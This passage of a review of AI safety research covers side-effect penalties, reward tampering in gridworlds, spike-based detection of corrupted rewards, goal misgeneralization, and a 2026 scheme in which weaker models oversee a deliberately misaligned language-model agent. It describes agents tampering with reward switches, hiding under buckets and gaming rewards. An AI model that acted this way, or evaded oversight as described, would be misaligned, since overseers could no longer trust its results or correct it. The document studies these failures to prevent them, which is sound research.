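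Both measures count how much the agent changes but not whether the change is bad, and a better baseline would not fix this. Lindner and colleagues imagined a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of its waste. It would choose a reaction that releases 1 kilogram of poison over one that releases 10 kilograms of oxygen. A larger λ might make the controller shut the plant down, and a smaller one would still favor the poison. A designer using AUP could in principle give more weight to auxiliary goals that depend on clean air, but would then be specifying values again, which the method was supposed to avoid.

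### From gridworlds to SafeLife

In 2019 it was also unclear whether an agent could still do useful work under such penalties. Barnett quotes the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, who doubted that an AUP agent could do anything useful. Shah thought it was hard for a measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still permit useful actions. Barnett found the gridworld results less persuasive than the intuitive arguments for the measures.

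In a comment on Barnett's post, Turner agreed that these were about the right requirements but said his aim had changed. His first version of AUP had used all computable goals and given simpler ones more weight, much as AIXI weights programs. He now called this a mistake, because what mattered was whether people could still get the AI to do what they wanted, not whether the AI was able to do it. For example, a thief could easily return a stolen television, but the owner may not be able to make the thief do so. Turner therefore wanted to penalize agents for gaining or losing power, and power-seeking became the subject of his thesis. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he said the 2019 paper had laid the foundation for how he thought about side effects.

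A larger test environment soon let researchers measure how much useful work a penalized agent could do. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) released an open-source game from the Partnership on AI, a San Francisco non-profit. They worried that methods developed on a few hand-built grids would work only on those grids, so the game generates new levels automatically.

SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three living neighbors, and a living cell dies unless it has two or three. Small changes can therefore spread far. The agent moves through the grid and can create or destroy the cells next to it. It earns 3 points for each living cell it adds to a marked area, 1 point for each red cell it removes and 1 point for reaching the exit.

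Green cells have no effect on the reward, but many form fragile patterns that an agent can easily destroy. The hidden safety score measures how far their final arrangement differs from what it would have been without the agent. Some levels contain spawners, which create new cells at random, so the arrangement without the agent varies from run to run. Wainwright and Eckersley therefore averaged the arrangement over 1,000 time steps, with and without the agent, and compared the two averages. As with the performance functions in DeepMind's gridworlds, users were not supposed to train agents on this score.

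Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, adapted AUP to this game. DeepMind's gridworlds have dozens of states, while SafeLife has billions, so assigning a random reward to each state would have been impossible to learn from. Turner and colleagues used a network that compresses images of the game:

1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps, and the network learns to compress each image into a single number.
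2. That number becomes the only auxiliary reward. For a million steps, the software learns how much of it the agent could collect from each situation.
3. The agent trains on the real task for another 3.9 million steps, with a penalty for changing that value. The weight λ rises from 0.001 to 0.1, so that the agent learns the task before the penalty becomes strong.

The auxiliary reward has no obvious meaning, and nobody chose it to protect green cells. The table compares the AUP agent with one trained with PPO, a standard RL algorithm, and no penalty.

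| Task | Reward compared with PPO | Side effects compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | Higher | 27.8% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Create cells, more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Create cells near random spawners | 111% | 39% |

AUP reduced side effects on every task and lowered the reward on only one. This result weakens Shah's doubt about usefulness, at least for agents of this kind. AUP was also practical to run, taking about 8 hours per run on one graphics processor, compared with 6 for PPO.

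A much simpler penalty, applied for every cell that differed from its starting value, caused fewer side effects than AUP when the agent had to remove red cells and when there were more green patterns. But the agent always earned less reward with it than with AUP, and near the spawners it usually earned none because it wandered erratically. AUP's advantage is clearest in environments that also change by themselves, where a starting-state baseline should fail.

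The 27.8 percent figure probably makes AUP look more reliable than it was. In separate runs on the same task, AUP earned 98 percent of PPO's reward and caused just over half the side effects PPO did. Results varied with the randomly generated levels, and the main comparison scored agents on the levels they had trained on. More auxiliary rewards had helped in the gridworlds, but using four or eight here made the results worse, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why.

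SafeLife also partly tests an objection from Lindner and colleagues. They argued that in a chaotic world, where every action changes almost everything, a strong penalty stops the agent from acting and a weak one does not distinguish harmless changes from serious ones. The Game of Life is chaotic, and AUP still reduced the damage. But the useful range of λ was narrow. A final value of 0.1 worked well, 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Lindner and colleagues warned that lowering λ in steps may turn an agent that does nothing directly into an unsafe one.

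### From penalties to language-model agents

In 2022, another AI Safety Camp team published *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, in which Schimpf and Fluri compared relative reachability, AUP and future tasks against three requirements. A method should offer guarantees before the agent first acts in the real world, work when the agent cannot observe everything, and permit drastic actions when necessary. They concluded that none of the methods met all three, but gave AUP partial credit for its mathematical results. They ran no experiments.

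One of their arguments concerns a specific gap in the future-tasks method. Suppose a destructive AI will appear unless the agent prevents it. In the imaginary world where the agent does nothing, the destructive AI wins and no future task is achievable. The method gives credit for a future task only if the agent's imaginary copy could also complete it, so the real agent gets no credit whatever it does and has no remaining reason to avoid side effects.

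Their objection that AUP needs long simulations of the future is weaker, because the SafeLife version compares only one action with one step of doing nothing. But the same kind of comparison missed the delayed effect of the off-switch.

A reader suggested that an agent could stop and ask a human supervisor whenever its task seemed to require a drastic action. Schimpf and Fluri found this promising for systems that make few decisions. But they replied that almost every decision rules something else out, so people might end up making nearly all the decisions.

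Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, applied AUP's penalty to language-model agents and used other models as overseers. They named three limits of the original method: it has to compute the best possible value for every auxiliary goal, it gives no principled way to choose λ, and it cannot guarantee how often harm will occur. Their version replaces the auxiliary goals with scores qᵢ from overseers, such as smaller language models or simple safety checks. The penalty for an action a is:

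Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

Here a₀ is a cautious default, such as doing nothing or deferring to someone else. The penalty only requires that the overseers' scores change when the agent proposes something very different from the default, not that the overseers agree on the best action.

The system also adjusts λ as it runs. After each action it observes a loss ℓ, for example 1 if the action caused harm and 0 if it did not, and then updates the weight:

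λ_new = λ + η(ℓ − α)

α is the rate of harm the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.1, each harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.005. The weight therefore stays level when one action in 20 is harmful. If harm becomes more frequent, λ rises and the agent keeps closer to the default.

Overman and Bayati tested this on software repairs, where weaker overseers restrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent, and on text-based games that record unethical choices. In both, the rate of harm stayed close to the chosen target. The method addresses the problem of choosing λ more directly than the earlier papers do, but the system must find out afterwards whether an action was harmful. The guarantee also assumes that a sufficiently cautious agent will stop causing harm. An agent that always falls back on the default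 meets this assumption only if the default is safe, so the problem of the moving car remains.

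## Ordinary degree theses and course projects

Turner's work on side effects became a series of conference papers, but most degree theses are never published outside a university archive. Web searches for terms from the problem lists turn up several of these, from Gothenburg, Oslo, Hyderabad, Turin and Utrecht. Such searches favor English-language theses whose titles use the field's terms, so the theses they find may not be typical.

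### Two student essays from Gothenburg

The University of Gothenburg's archive dates two relevant works to November 12, 2019. It labels both "student essay", so it is unclear whether they were written for a bachelor's or a master's degree.

In *Creating safer reward functions for reinforcement learning agents in the gridworld*, De Biase and Namgaudis (2019) borrowed goal-oriented action planning from video games, where a character uses it to search for a sequence of actions that will achieve its goal. They adapted it to machine learning and tested it in randomly generated gridworlds, the kind of varied layout that *Concrete Problems* had called for. They concluded that their agent was safer and learned faster than conventional methods, but they don't name those methods or give any figures in the abstract.

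The other essay, *AI Safe Exploration* (Koivisto, Crockett and Spångberg, 2019), probably applies the Oxford method for blocking catastrophic actions, with a small test of whether it works in a new setting. Koivisto and colleagues built a "blocker" to replace the human overseer of an agent that learns in dangerous simulated environments. The blocker's name and purpose match the scheme that Saunders and colleagues had published two years earlier, but Koivisto and colleagues used free gridworld software instead of Atari games. Their agent avoided catastrophes and found a path to the goal in 17 of 18 runs, and they attributed the one failure to the blocker needing more data. With so few runs, the true failure rate could be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 27 percent.

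### Evolving agents that can tamper with their reward

Mathias Nilsen's master's thesis at the University of Oslo, *Reward Tampering and Evolutionary Computation* (2021), has a clearer connection to the lists. Its subtitle is "A study of concrete AI-safety problems using Evolutionary Algorithms", and it uses DeepMind's open-source gridworlds. The thesis takes its specific problem from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019). Reward tampering is a form of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. The agent can change the reward function or falsify its inputs.

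Nilsen tested one environment for each kind. In "Rocks and Diamonds", which was not among the nine original gridworlds, the agent gets 1 point per step while a diamond is in the goal area and loses 1 point for each rock there. The grid also has two switches, which represent a robot gaining access to the computer that runs its reward code. One switch makes each rock add a point instead of subtracting one. If the agent presses it and pushes the diamond and all three rocks into the goal area, it earns 4 points per step, while the hidden safety score falls by 2. Tampering can earn up to 300 points in an episode, compared with 93 for the best honest behavior. The second environment was the tomato garden, where a bucket over the agent's head makes every plant look watered.

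Standard RL improves one agent. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of them, in this case neural networks:

1. Each network plays an episode, and the software records its reward and behavior.
2. A selection rule decides which networks survive.
3. The software makes new networks by copying the survivors with random changes, and sometimes by combining two of them.
4. The cycle repeats, for a million episodes per run in Nilsen's experiments.

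Nilsen thought a population with many different ways of doing a task might keep some honest ones, even if cheating scores higher. He compared four existing algorithms, running each ten times.

| Algorithm | Which networks survive | Best safety score in Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| NEAT | Those with the highest reward, within groups of similarly built networks | Fell to 0 |
| Novelty search | Those that behave least like the others, whatever their reward | 93, though some runs lost it for a time |
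| Novelty search with local competition | Those that behave unusually, or that earn more than networks with similar behavior | 93 in all ten runs |
| MAP-Elites | The highest earner in each cell of a grid of possible behaviors | 93 in all ten runs |

NEAT gradually replaced its honest networks with ones that earned more by tampering. The other three algorithms kept at least one honest network because they protected unusual behavior.

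However, these three algorithms relied on Nilsen to specify which differences in behavior mattered. They compare networks using a description of what each one did, and for this environment he chose the final position of the diamond and the rocks. The hidden safety score depends on whether those same objects are in the goal area. For the tomato garden, he used the number of plants watered and the number of squares visited, and acknowledged that one could call this too task-specific.

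Nilsen therefore repeated the experiments with a generic description that needed no knowledge of the task. For the two novelty search algorithms, this description was the list of all 100 moves in an episode. MAP-Elites could not store a grid with 100 dimensions, so it used the number of moves in each of the four directions. This put MAP-Elites at a disadvantage that the thesis does not mention. Its grid had 10,000 cells, but a network could reach fewer than a tenth of them because the four counts always add up to 100.

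In the tomato garden, all three algorithms did significantly worse with the generic description. Under novelty search with local competition, the entire population ended up near the maximum reward for wearing the bucket. In Rocks and Diamonds, plain novelty search failed, while the other two algorithms showed no statistically significant loss of safety. But with ten runs and a strict significance threshold of 0.01, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference, and both algorithms' best safety scores declined during the runs.

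A larger problem is finding the safe network. Nilsen judged each run by the best hidden safety score in its final population, which shows only that the population contained a safe network. A user who could see only the reward would pick the network with the highest reward, which tampers in both environments. Diversity would help if a person inspected a sample of behaviors before choosing one, but Nilsen's experiments did not test this.

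The comparison with DeepMind's results also needs care. Nilsen chose a million evaluations to match the number Leike and colleagues had used, but each of his evaluations was an episode of 100 steps rather than a single step, so his algorithms had about 100 times as much experience.

The thesis applies known algorithms to existing environments, but it also modestly extends earlier work. The tomato garden result was not obvious beforehand, and it shows that variety alone does not protect against tampering if the algorithm has no information about which differences matter. The experiments took a lot of computing time for a student project. Nilsen estimated 50,000 processor-hours, including preliminary tests, or 5.7 years on a single processor. The Norwegian Research and Education Cloud supplied the machines.

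### Side effects that add up

Aishwarya Srivastava's thesis for a Master of Science by Research at the International Institute of Information Technology, Hyderabad, is about side effects that are tolerable once but not many times. A passenger may accept a self-driving car that speeds through one puddle, but not one that keeps splashing pedestrians. Such effects are non-Markovian in an MDP where the car's state includes its position and speed but not how many puddles it has already hit. A penalty based only on the current state and action would be the same for the first splash and the tenth.

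Srivastava's *Mitigating Negative Side Effects* (2023) cites *Concrete Problems*, but its problem came more directly from a group in the United States. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022), Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein had studied agents whose designers left out details that seemed irrelevant to the task, such as the effect of pushing a box across a rug. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation penalize change in general, whereas their agent learns from feedback which effects people dislike. It then makes a new plan that avoids those effects without losing more than a set amount of task performance, called the slack. Their definition of a side effect covered whole sequences of actions, but their method handled only effects that appear immediately after an action, and Srivastava set out to handle the later ones.

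The method, controller-assisted safe planning (CASP), has three stages. First, a labeler, typically a person, labels recordings of the agent's behavior as having no, mild or severe side effects.

The second stage learns a small memory called a finite state controller. After each action, a function supplied by the designer reduces the situation to a few facts, such as whether the car is going fast, is in a puddle or is near pedestrians. The controller then moves from one of its nodes to another, and when the trip ends it predicts the category of side effect. The nodes have no preset meanings. The software starts with random probabilities for the moves between nodes, finds which paths best explain the labels, adjusts the probabilities to match and repeats until the fit stops improving.

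In the third stage, the agent plans with the controller's node u as part of its situation, along with the ordinary state s. The planner chooses numbers y(u, s, a), which measure how often the agent will take action a in that situation, with later occasions counting for less. It solves:

maximize Σ r(s, a) · y(u, s, a)

subject to y(c) ≤ α_c for each category of side effect c

and V\* − Σ r(s, a) · y(u, s, a) ≤ ζ

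Here V\* is the best return the agent could get by ignoring side effects, ζ is the slack, y(c) is the predicted frequency of side effect c, and α_c is the frequency the user will accept. Further constraints limit y to frequencies that are possible in the environment. The solution converts directly into a policy. If y is 3 for driving slowly and 1 for driving fast in the same situation, the agent drives slowly three quarters of the time.

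The experiments discount later events by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a side effect recorded at the end of a 50-step trip counts as only about 0.6 of an effect. If a user sets a limit of 10 percent, the side effect could therefore occur on about 17 percent of such trips.

### What the Hyderabad experiments tested

Srivastava used two simulated tasks on 15-by-15 grids, both from earlier work. In one, an agent pushes a box to a goal. Dirtying up to a quarter of a rug is a mild side effect, and dirtying more is a severe one. The agent can avoid dirtying the rug by wrapping the box, which counts as five moves. In the other, a car can drive fast or slowly. Driving fast through puddles for more than a quarter of the route is a mild side effect, and doing so near pedestrians is a severe one.

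The controller learned from 75 labeled trips in the box task and 300 in the driving task. With four nodes, it predicted the right category about 67 percent of the time in both tasks. Accuracy reached 91 percent with eight nodes in the box task and 89 percent with seven in the driving task, and Srivastava used these sizes for planning. The figures are probably a little high, because the software kept whichever of ten training attempts scored best on the test examples.

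The main comparison was with the method of Saisubramanian and colleagues, including a version with perfect knowledge of the side effects. The table shows how often side effects occurred over 10,000 simulated trips when the agent could give up 20 percent of its task performance and had to avoid side effects entirely. The "cumulative" rows count only severe side effects.

| Test | Original policy | Earlier method with perfect knowledge | CASP |
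|---|---|---|---|
| Box, immediate effects | 97% | 97% | 0% |
| Driving, immediate effects | 100% | 100% | 0.05% |
| Box, cumulative effects | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Driving, cumulative effects | 100% | 99% | 0% |

With a slack of 15 percent, CASP found no solution to either version of the box task.

The earlier method failed even on the immediate effects it was designed for, and Srivastava showed why with a tiny version of the box task. The total slack was 5, exactly the amount needed to wrap the box. The earlier method divides the slack among states by multiplying it by 1 minus the discount factor, so the agent could use only 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 in any one state, too little to wrap the box. CASP applies the slack to the whole trip, so the agent can use it all at once.

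This is a useful finding about the earlier method, but it makes the value of the controller's memory harder to judge. An agent with a single budget but no memory might have done just as well in much of the table. In the box task, avoiding side effects entirely means keeping a dirty box off the rug, which doesn't require counting dirty squares. In the driving task, every failure of the original policy was severe, and speeding through one puddle near pedestrians is enough to cause a severe failure. The memory matters more in Srivastava's other tests, which allowed some side effects. Larger controllers generally did better in those tests, although a nine-node controller did worse than a seven-node one in the driving task because it had fitted its training examples too closely.

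CASP also relies on the designer to list the facts the controller should track. A designer who forgot that puddles matter would probably leave them off this list too.

Even so, Srivastava's thesis extends the work of Sandhya Saisubramanian and colleagues. It gives a method for a class of side effects they had defined but not solved, and it explains a failure in their own method. The work became a full paper with an oral presentation at AAAI 2023, a major AI conference, and the code is public. It was not a typical student project, however, because Srivastava had help from people whose work the thesis improved on. The acknowledgments credit Saisubramanian with speeding up the search for a solution, and she and Shlomo Zilberstein, her coauthor on the earlier method, also coauthored the conference paper.

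The 2022 workshop paper *All's Well That Ends Well* takes nearly the opposite approach to history. It proposes "distance-impact penalties", which depend only on the agent's final effect on its surroundings. One way to do this is to penalize each step by the change in distance from the starting state. If an agent moves a vase 3 meters away and then puts it back, the penalties of +3 and −3 cancel out. Such a penalty would not count the splashed pedestrians in Srivastava's example if they had dried off by the end of the trip. The paper includes proofs and gridworld experiments. It is not known whether it began as a master's project.

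### Theses with other roots

A thesis on one of the five problems need not have been influenced by the 2016 list. An engineer who wants to train a machine outside a simulator, for example, has practical reasons to study safe exploration. Basler (2021) studied an existing algorithm that adds a protective layer to ordinary RL in *Safe Exploration with Safety Layer and reward shaping*, a master's thesis in aerospace engineering at the Politecnico di Torino. The algorithm worked well when the danger lay at the edges of the environment but less well elsewhere, and Basler tried to improve it.

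Students also took up problems beyond the original lists. *Detecting and Mitigating Goal Misgeneralisation with Logical Interpretability Tools*, a master's thesis in Utrecht University's archive, is about agents that keep their skills in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. It introduces a new collection of toy environments and uses algorithms that extract logical rules to help interpret the agents. Like the gridworlds, these environments isolate a failure in a very small world, though the problem has a newer name.

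### From the list to the classroom

Parts of the 2016 list had reached a large introductory course by 2023. In *The AI Alignment Problem*, their slides for Stanford's general AI course CS221, Caldwell, Kwak and Rivera cover reward hacking and negative side effects. They ask how to ensure that an AI agent "won't game its reward function". Amodei and colleagues had asked the same question about their cleaning robot in almost the same words. The slides' question about side effects is also very close to the one in the list, but the slides do not mention *Concrete Problems*. For side effects they cite a 2021 article by Saisubramanian and others, which is also the source of their example of a vehicle that splashes pedestrians.

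Caldwell and colleagues use the concepts more broadly than the 2016 list did. They give a standard example of reward hacking, a robot that was supposed to move a block across a table and moved the table instead. But they also include a lawyer who submitted court cases that ChatGPT had invented, although it is unclear what reward the chatbot was exploiting. Their examples of side effects include an AI system that displaces all the workers in an industry. The 2016 list was about accidents that a better-designed agent could avoid, whereas replacing workers might be the reason an employer buys such a system. In their slides, Caldwell and colleagues ask students to describe the problems, find examples and consider the ethics. They do not propose experiments, which were the main purpose of the original list.

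People also encountered this research through reading groups. An outline for a March 2022 journal-club talk covers the five problems, then presents the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues as a response to them.

Course projects are harder to trace than theses because universities usually archive theses but leave students to publish course projects themselves. One that did appear online is jonaac's *Reinforcement Learning Safety Project*, which its code page dates to winter 2018. The author, then in the last year of an undergraduate program, wrote two gridworlds and a learning algorithm without machine learning libraries. The agent learned the best policy in both gridworlds while staying safe. The project added no new method, but the author's page, *An Introduction to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as the foundation for a later master's thesis.

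*Safety Distance*, an undated write-up by a group whose status is unknown, is rarer because it describes an unfinished project. The group started from DeepMind's lava world, in which the lava moves between training and testing. They wanted to give the agent a warning signal that would work wherever the lava was. Their measure is high when the agent is far from places where conditions change abruptly, and low when it is close. They planned to add this number to the agent's reward so that the agent would keep away from unfamiliar hazards. They ran out of time before connecting the measure to a learning algorithm, so they never found out whether an agent would avoid the lava or stay too far away to reach the goal.

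## Two AI Safety Camp projects: corrupted rewards and goal misgeneralization

Most of these students worked within a degree program or with a supervisor. AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, gave newcomers another way to enter the field. It puts them into small teams, gives them a deadline and introduces them to experienced researchers. One of its first teams wrote the side-effects gridworlds that Turner and DeepMind later used. A team from the second camp worked on agents that receive false rewards, and a team from the fifth gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, the problem the Utrecht thesis addressed.

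### How the camp works

At the early camps, teams chose a topic, prepared over the internet, then met for an intensive research sprint. AI Safety Camp collected feedback from 21 participants in a ten-day sprint, apparently at the second camp. On average, they rated the sprint 4.5 out of 5, but the preparation only 3.3 and the topic-generation process 3.2. One participant told newcomers to expect "presentable, but not publishable results". Support from senior researchers was uneven. One team received detailed comments from three advisers, while another participant got less help than expected.

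The fifth camp ran online for four months in 2021. According to AI Safety Camp's summary, it had six teams, several with an outside mentor. One team worked on safe exploration with Michael Cohen, who had designed a pessimistic agent with Marcus Hutter in 2020. That agent asks a safe mentor for help in unfamiliar situations, but it needs too much computation for all but the simplest environments. The team built a version that needs less computation. It estimates a range of possible values for each action and judges the action by a value from the lower half of that range. In a gridworld bordered by cliffs, the team's agent never fell off, did better than its mentor and eventually stopped asking for help. The camp's records list only software for this project, not a paper.

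AI Safety Camp keeps a public list of what its teams produced. The table counts the entries for the first five camps, using the list's own labels.

| Camp | Papers | Software | Blog posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Fifth | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 8 | 16 |

The 29 entries cover fewer than 29 projects, since the goal misgeneralization team has three of them, including a video labeled as a blog post. The list is also incomplete, and readers are asked to add missing work. Two of the six teams from the fifth camp do not appear, and a journal article on a topic from that camp is listed under the seventh.

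AI Safety Camp (2025) reported on 27 projects from the tenth camp, which ran online from January to April 2025. Their outputs include three papers and a survey of research on language models. Most of the other projects produced talks, posts or code. Comparing these results with those of earlier camps is not quite fair, because papers can take years. One team started a paper at the first camp in early 2018 and released it in December 2020. The subjects had also changed, as most of the technical projects in 2025 studied language models, and four projects dealt with policy or with campaigns to pause or stop AI development.

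A camp can also matter through the people it trains. For its *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Arb Research looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. It found 21 who had no AI publications beforehand but later published something other than their camp project and its follow-ups. After excluding people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, Arb judged that 8 had plausibly changed careers because of the camp. It estimated that 5 to 10 percent of participants become safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. However, the camp commissioned the assessment, and Arb's co-founder Gavin Leech had been on the 2018 side-effects team. The assessment did not cover the quality of participants' research.

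### Rewards that an agent cannot trust

The second camp's project started from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), a paper by researchers at DeepMind and the Australian National University. The paper describes a hypothetical house robot that discovers it can short-circuit its reward sensor by standing in the shower. The sensor then reports the maximum reward, although the robot is doing nothing useful.

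They described such cases with a corrupt-reward MDP, an ordinary MDP with two rewards for each state. The true reward R(s) measures what the designer wants. The agent sees only the observed reward C(s), which may differ from R(s) in some states. Faulty sensors, badly written reward functions and deliberate tampering can all cause this difference. The agent's task is to earn as much true reward as possible, and its regret is how far it falls short of the most it could have earned.

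Without further assumptions, no agent can reliably earn high true reward when the rewards it observes may be corrupted. Suppose a task lasts 100 steps and each state has a true reward between 0 and 1. Every possible world has a mirror world in which a state worth R is instead worth 1 − R, but different corruption makes the observed rewards the same. The agent gets the same information in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If it earns 70 points in one, it earns 30 in the other. If scores of 0 and 100 are both possible, its regret (the shortfall from the best possible score) is at least 50 in one of the two worlds. Everitt and colleagues proved the general version, in which every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

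The robot cannot solve this by baking cakes instead of showering, because as far as it can tell, the reward for cakes could be false and the reward for showering correct.

Everitt and colleagues then limited the number of corrupt states and made the environment easier to move around in. Even so, an agent that tried to infer the true reward did almost as badly as possible in some cases. With ten states that might be corrupt, it could lose an average of 0.9 points per step out of a maximum of 1.

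They found that an agent can avoid this problem if it can learn about a state's reward while in a different state, for example from a human evaluation. If at most one state distorts what the agent learns there, checking a reward from three different states is enough, because at least two will give the correct value. An ordinary RL agent can't do this because it sees a state's reward, such as the shower's, only while in that state.

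### Looking for spikes

Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assumed that true rewards change gradually from one state to the next, while false rewards appear as sudden spikes. They made this assumption to avoid relying on a second source of information about the rewards.

The designer has to supply a distance d(x, y) between every two states. The true rewards of two states may not differ by more than this distance. If two neighboring squares are 1 unit apart and their observed rewards differ by 4, the pair breaks the rule by 3. One way to measure how suspicious a state x is, given a set of states A, is to add up these excesses:

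V(x) = Σ_{y in A} max(|C(x) − C(y)| − d(x, y), 0)

The formula in the paper has "min" in place of "max", but this must be a misprint, since the text describes a sum of the sizes of the violations. A simpler measure just counts the pairs that break the rule. With either measure, the method assumes that every corrupt state looks more suspicious than every honest one. The algorithm then has four steps:

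1. Calculate V for each state, comparing it with all the others.
2. Sort the states from most to least suspicious.
3. Go down the list, comparing each state only with those not yet marked as corrupt. If it still breaks the rule, mark it as corrupt.
4. Stop at the first state that no longer breaks the rule.

The agent then replaces each corrupt reward with the lowest value consistent with the rewards in the honest states. For a corrupt state x, this is the maximum of R(y) − d(x, y) over the honest states y.

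The top row of one of the team's test grids can serve as a small example if we treat it as a complete environment. Neighboring squares are 1 unit apart.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Observed reward | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 11 |
| V, compared with all squares | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

E differs from D by 4 points at a distance of 1, an excess of 3, and from C by 3 points at a distance of 2, an excess of 1. The algorithm therefore checks E first and marks it. It checks D next, but D no longer breaks the rule once E is excluded, so the algorithm stops. Each of the four uncorrupted squares gives E a lowest possible value of 6 (10 − 4, 9 − 3, 8 − 2 and 7 − 1), which is its true reward.

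Small changes to the example make the method fail. If E displayed 8 instead of 11, it would be consistent with its neighbors and the algorithm would miss it. If D and E both displayed 11, C would become the most suspicious square, with a total of 3 against 2 for D and 1 for E. The algorithm would mark C, which is uncorrupted, find the remaining squares consistent with one another, and stop. A fault that affects a whole region can therefore make the uncorrupted states look corrupt. The switches in Nilsen's "Rocks and Diamonds" environment might cause this problem, because pressing one changes the rewards in every later state.

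Choosing the distances is also difficult. Several of DeepMind's gridworlds give 50 points for reaching a goal. If neighboring squares are 1 unit apart, this genuine reward looks like a large spike. If the distances are large enough to allow such a reward, smaller false rewards go unnoticed. Mancuso and colleagues acknowledged that their method needed many assumptions and suggested that future agents learn the distances from data.

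### Two corrupted gridworlds

The team tested a version of the algorithm that checks one episode at a time, so the agent does not need to know every state in advance. The agent starts in the bottom right corner of a five-by-five grid. The top left corner is worth 10 points per step, and squares farther from it are worth less. In the "Corners" grid, the other two corners display 11 points but are really worth 6. All the agents used PPO.

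| Grid | Training | Observed reward | True reward | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | PPO on observed rewards | 73 | 48 | 5,421 |
| Corners | PPO on true rewards | 64 | 64 | 31,410 |
| Corners | Spike detection on observed rewards | 64 | 64 | 57,000 |
| OnTheWay | PPO on observed rewards | 73 | 48 | 4,194 |
| OnTheWay | PPO on true rewards | 64 | 64 | 45,310 |
| OnTheWay | Spike detection on observed rewards | 64 | 64 | 94,380 |

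These totals fit episodes of eight moves. The ordinary agent crosses three squares worth 6 points each, reaches a false corner on its fourth move and stays there. It sees 18 + 5 × 11 = 73 points but earns only 18 + 5 × 6 = 48. An agent that heads for the real goal can collect 6 + 7 + 7 + 8 + 8 + 9 + 9 + 10 = 64.

With spike detection, the agent learned the best route in both grids, though it needed about twice as many episodes as an agent that could see the true rewards. Mancuso and colleagues warned that these episode counts are noisy.

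"OnTheWay" is the more informative test. It has two extra corrupt squares close to the goal, and the best route passes through one of them. The team had proved that the method works if some best route avoids all corrupt squares, so the proof does not cover this grid. The agent still succeeded because the same route had the highest total under the replacement rewards. The paper's diagram probably gives the wrong true reward for the extra squares. It shows 6, which would limit the best total to 62, but under the rule used for the rest of the grid they would be worth 8, which gives the reported 64.

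The experiments show that the method can work when reward corruption is spiky, but the team designed both grids to have this property. The experiments do not test whether corruption is spiky in more realistic environments.

### What the corruption project added

The project extends the 2017 paper. Everitt and colleagues had concluded that researchers needed to state more precisely how observed and true rewards are related. Mancuso and colleagues proposed such a relationship, gave an algorithm that uses it and proved when the algorithm works. They cite *Concrete Problems* for the open problem of misspecified rewards, but their definitions and the theorem they had to get around come from the 2017 paper.

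Agenda-setting researchers also helped directly. The team thanked Jan Leike, Rohin Shah and Geoffrey Irving for comments on early proposals, and Victoria Krakovna and Tom Everitt for later discussions. Leike, Krakovna and Everitt had all co-written "AI Safety Gridworlds".

Jason Mancuso worked at Dropout Labs and Alok Singh at Terrafuse. Tomasz Kisielewski was an independent researcher, and David Lindner listed ETH Zurich as his affiliation. It is unknown whether any of them was a student at the time. Lindner joined another team at the third camp and was later lead author on the 2021 critique of side-effect penalties.

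The team released *safe-grid-agents*, its software for training agents on gridworlds, with logs and the commands needed to repeat the experiments. The camp's list includes a presentation of the paper at a safety workshop in 2019, but no citations or outside users for the paper or the software. The list includes citations for several other projects, so the organizers probably knew of little uptake for this one.

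### Keeping the skill but losing the goal

In the corrupted gridworlds, the agent fails because it receives the wrong reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that receive the right reward throughout training but still learn the wrong goal. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2022.

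Distributional shift can cause two different kinds of failure. Suppose a robot learns to carry parcels to a red door that is always at the end of a corridor. If someone repaints the corridor and the robot drives into a wall, it has lost a skill, which Langosco and colleagues call a capability generalization failure. If someone moves the door and the robot still avoids every obstacle on its way to the end of the corridor, it has kept the skill but is pursuing the wrong goal, which they call goal misgeneralization. They argued that this second failure could be more dangerous because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do far more damage than one that breaks down.

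It also differs from reward hacking, because the parcel robot scores badly on a correct reward function, not highly on a faulty one.

Goal misgeneralization requires training that is varied enough for the agent to learn a robust skill. It also requires a proxy, another goal that correlates with the intended one in training but not afterwards. In the example, "go to the end of the corridor" is a proxy for "go to the red door". An agent is more likely to learn a proxy that is simpler to recognize or gives more frequent feedback than the intended goal.

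Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test. It compares two explanations of a sequence of moves τ:

- The "agent" explanation, p_agt(τ), is the probability of these moves if the policy is pursuing some goal, averaged over many possible goals.
- The "device" explanation, p_dev(τ), is their probability if the policy is following fixed rules without a goal, averaged over many possible rules.

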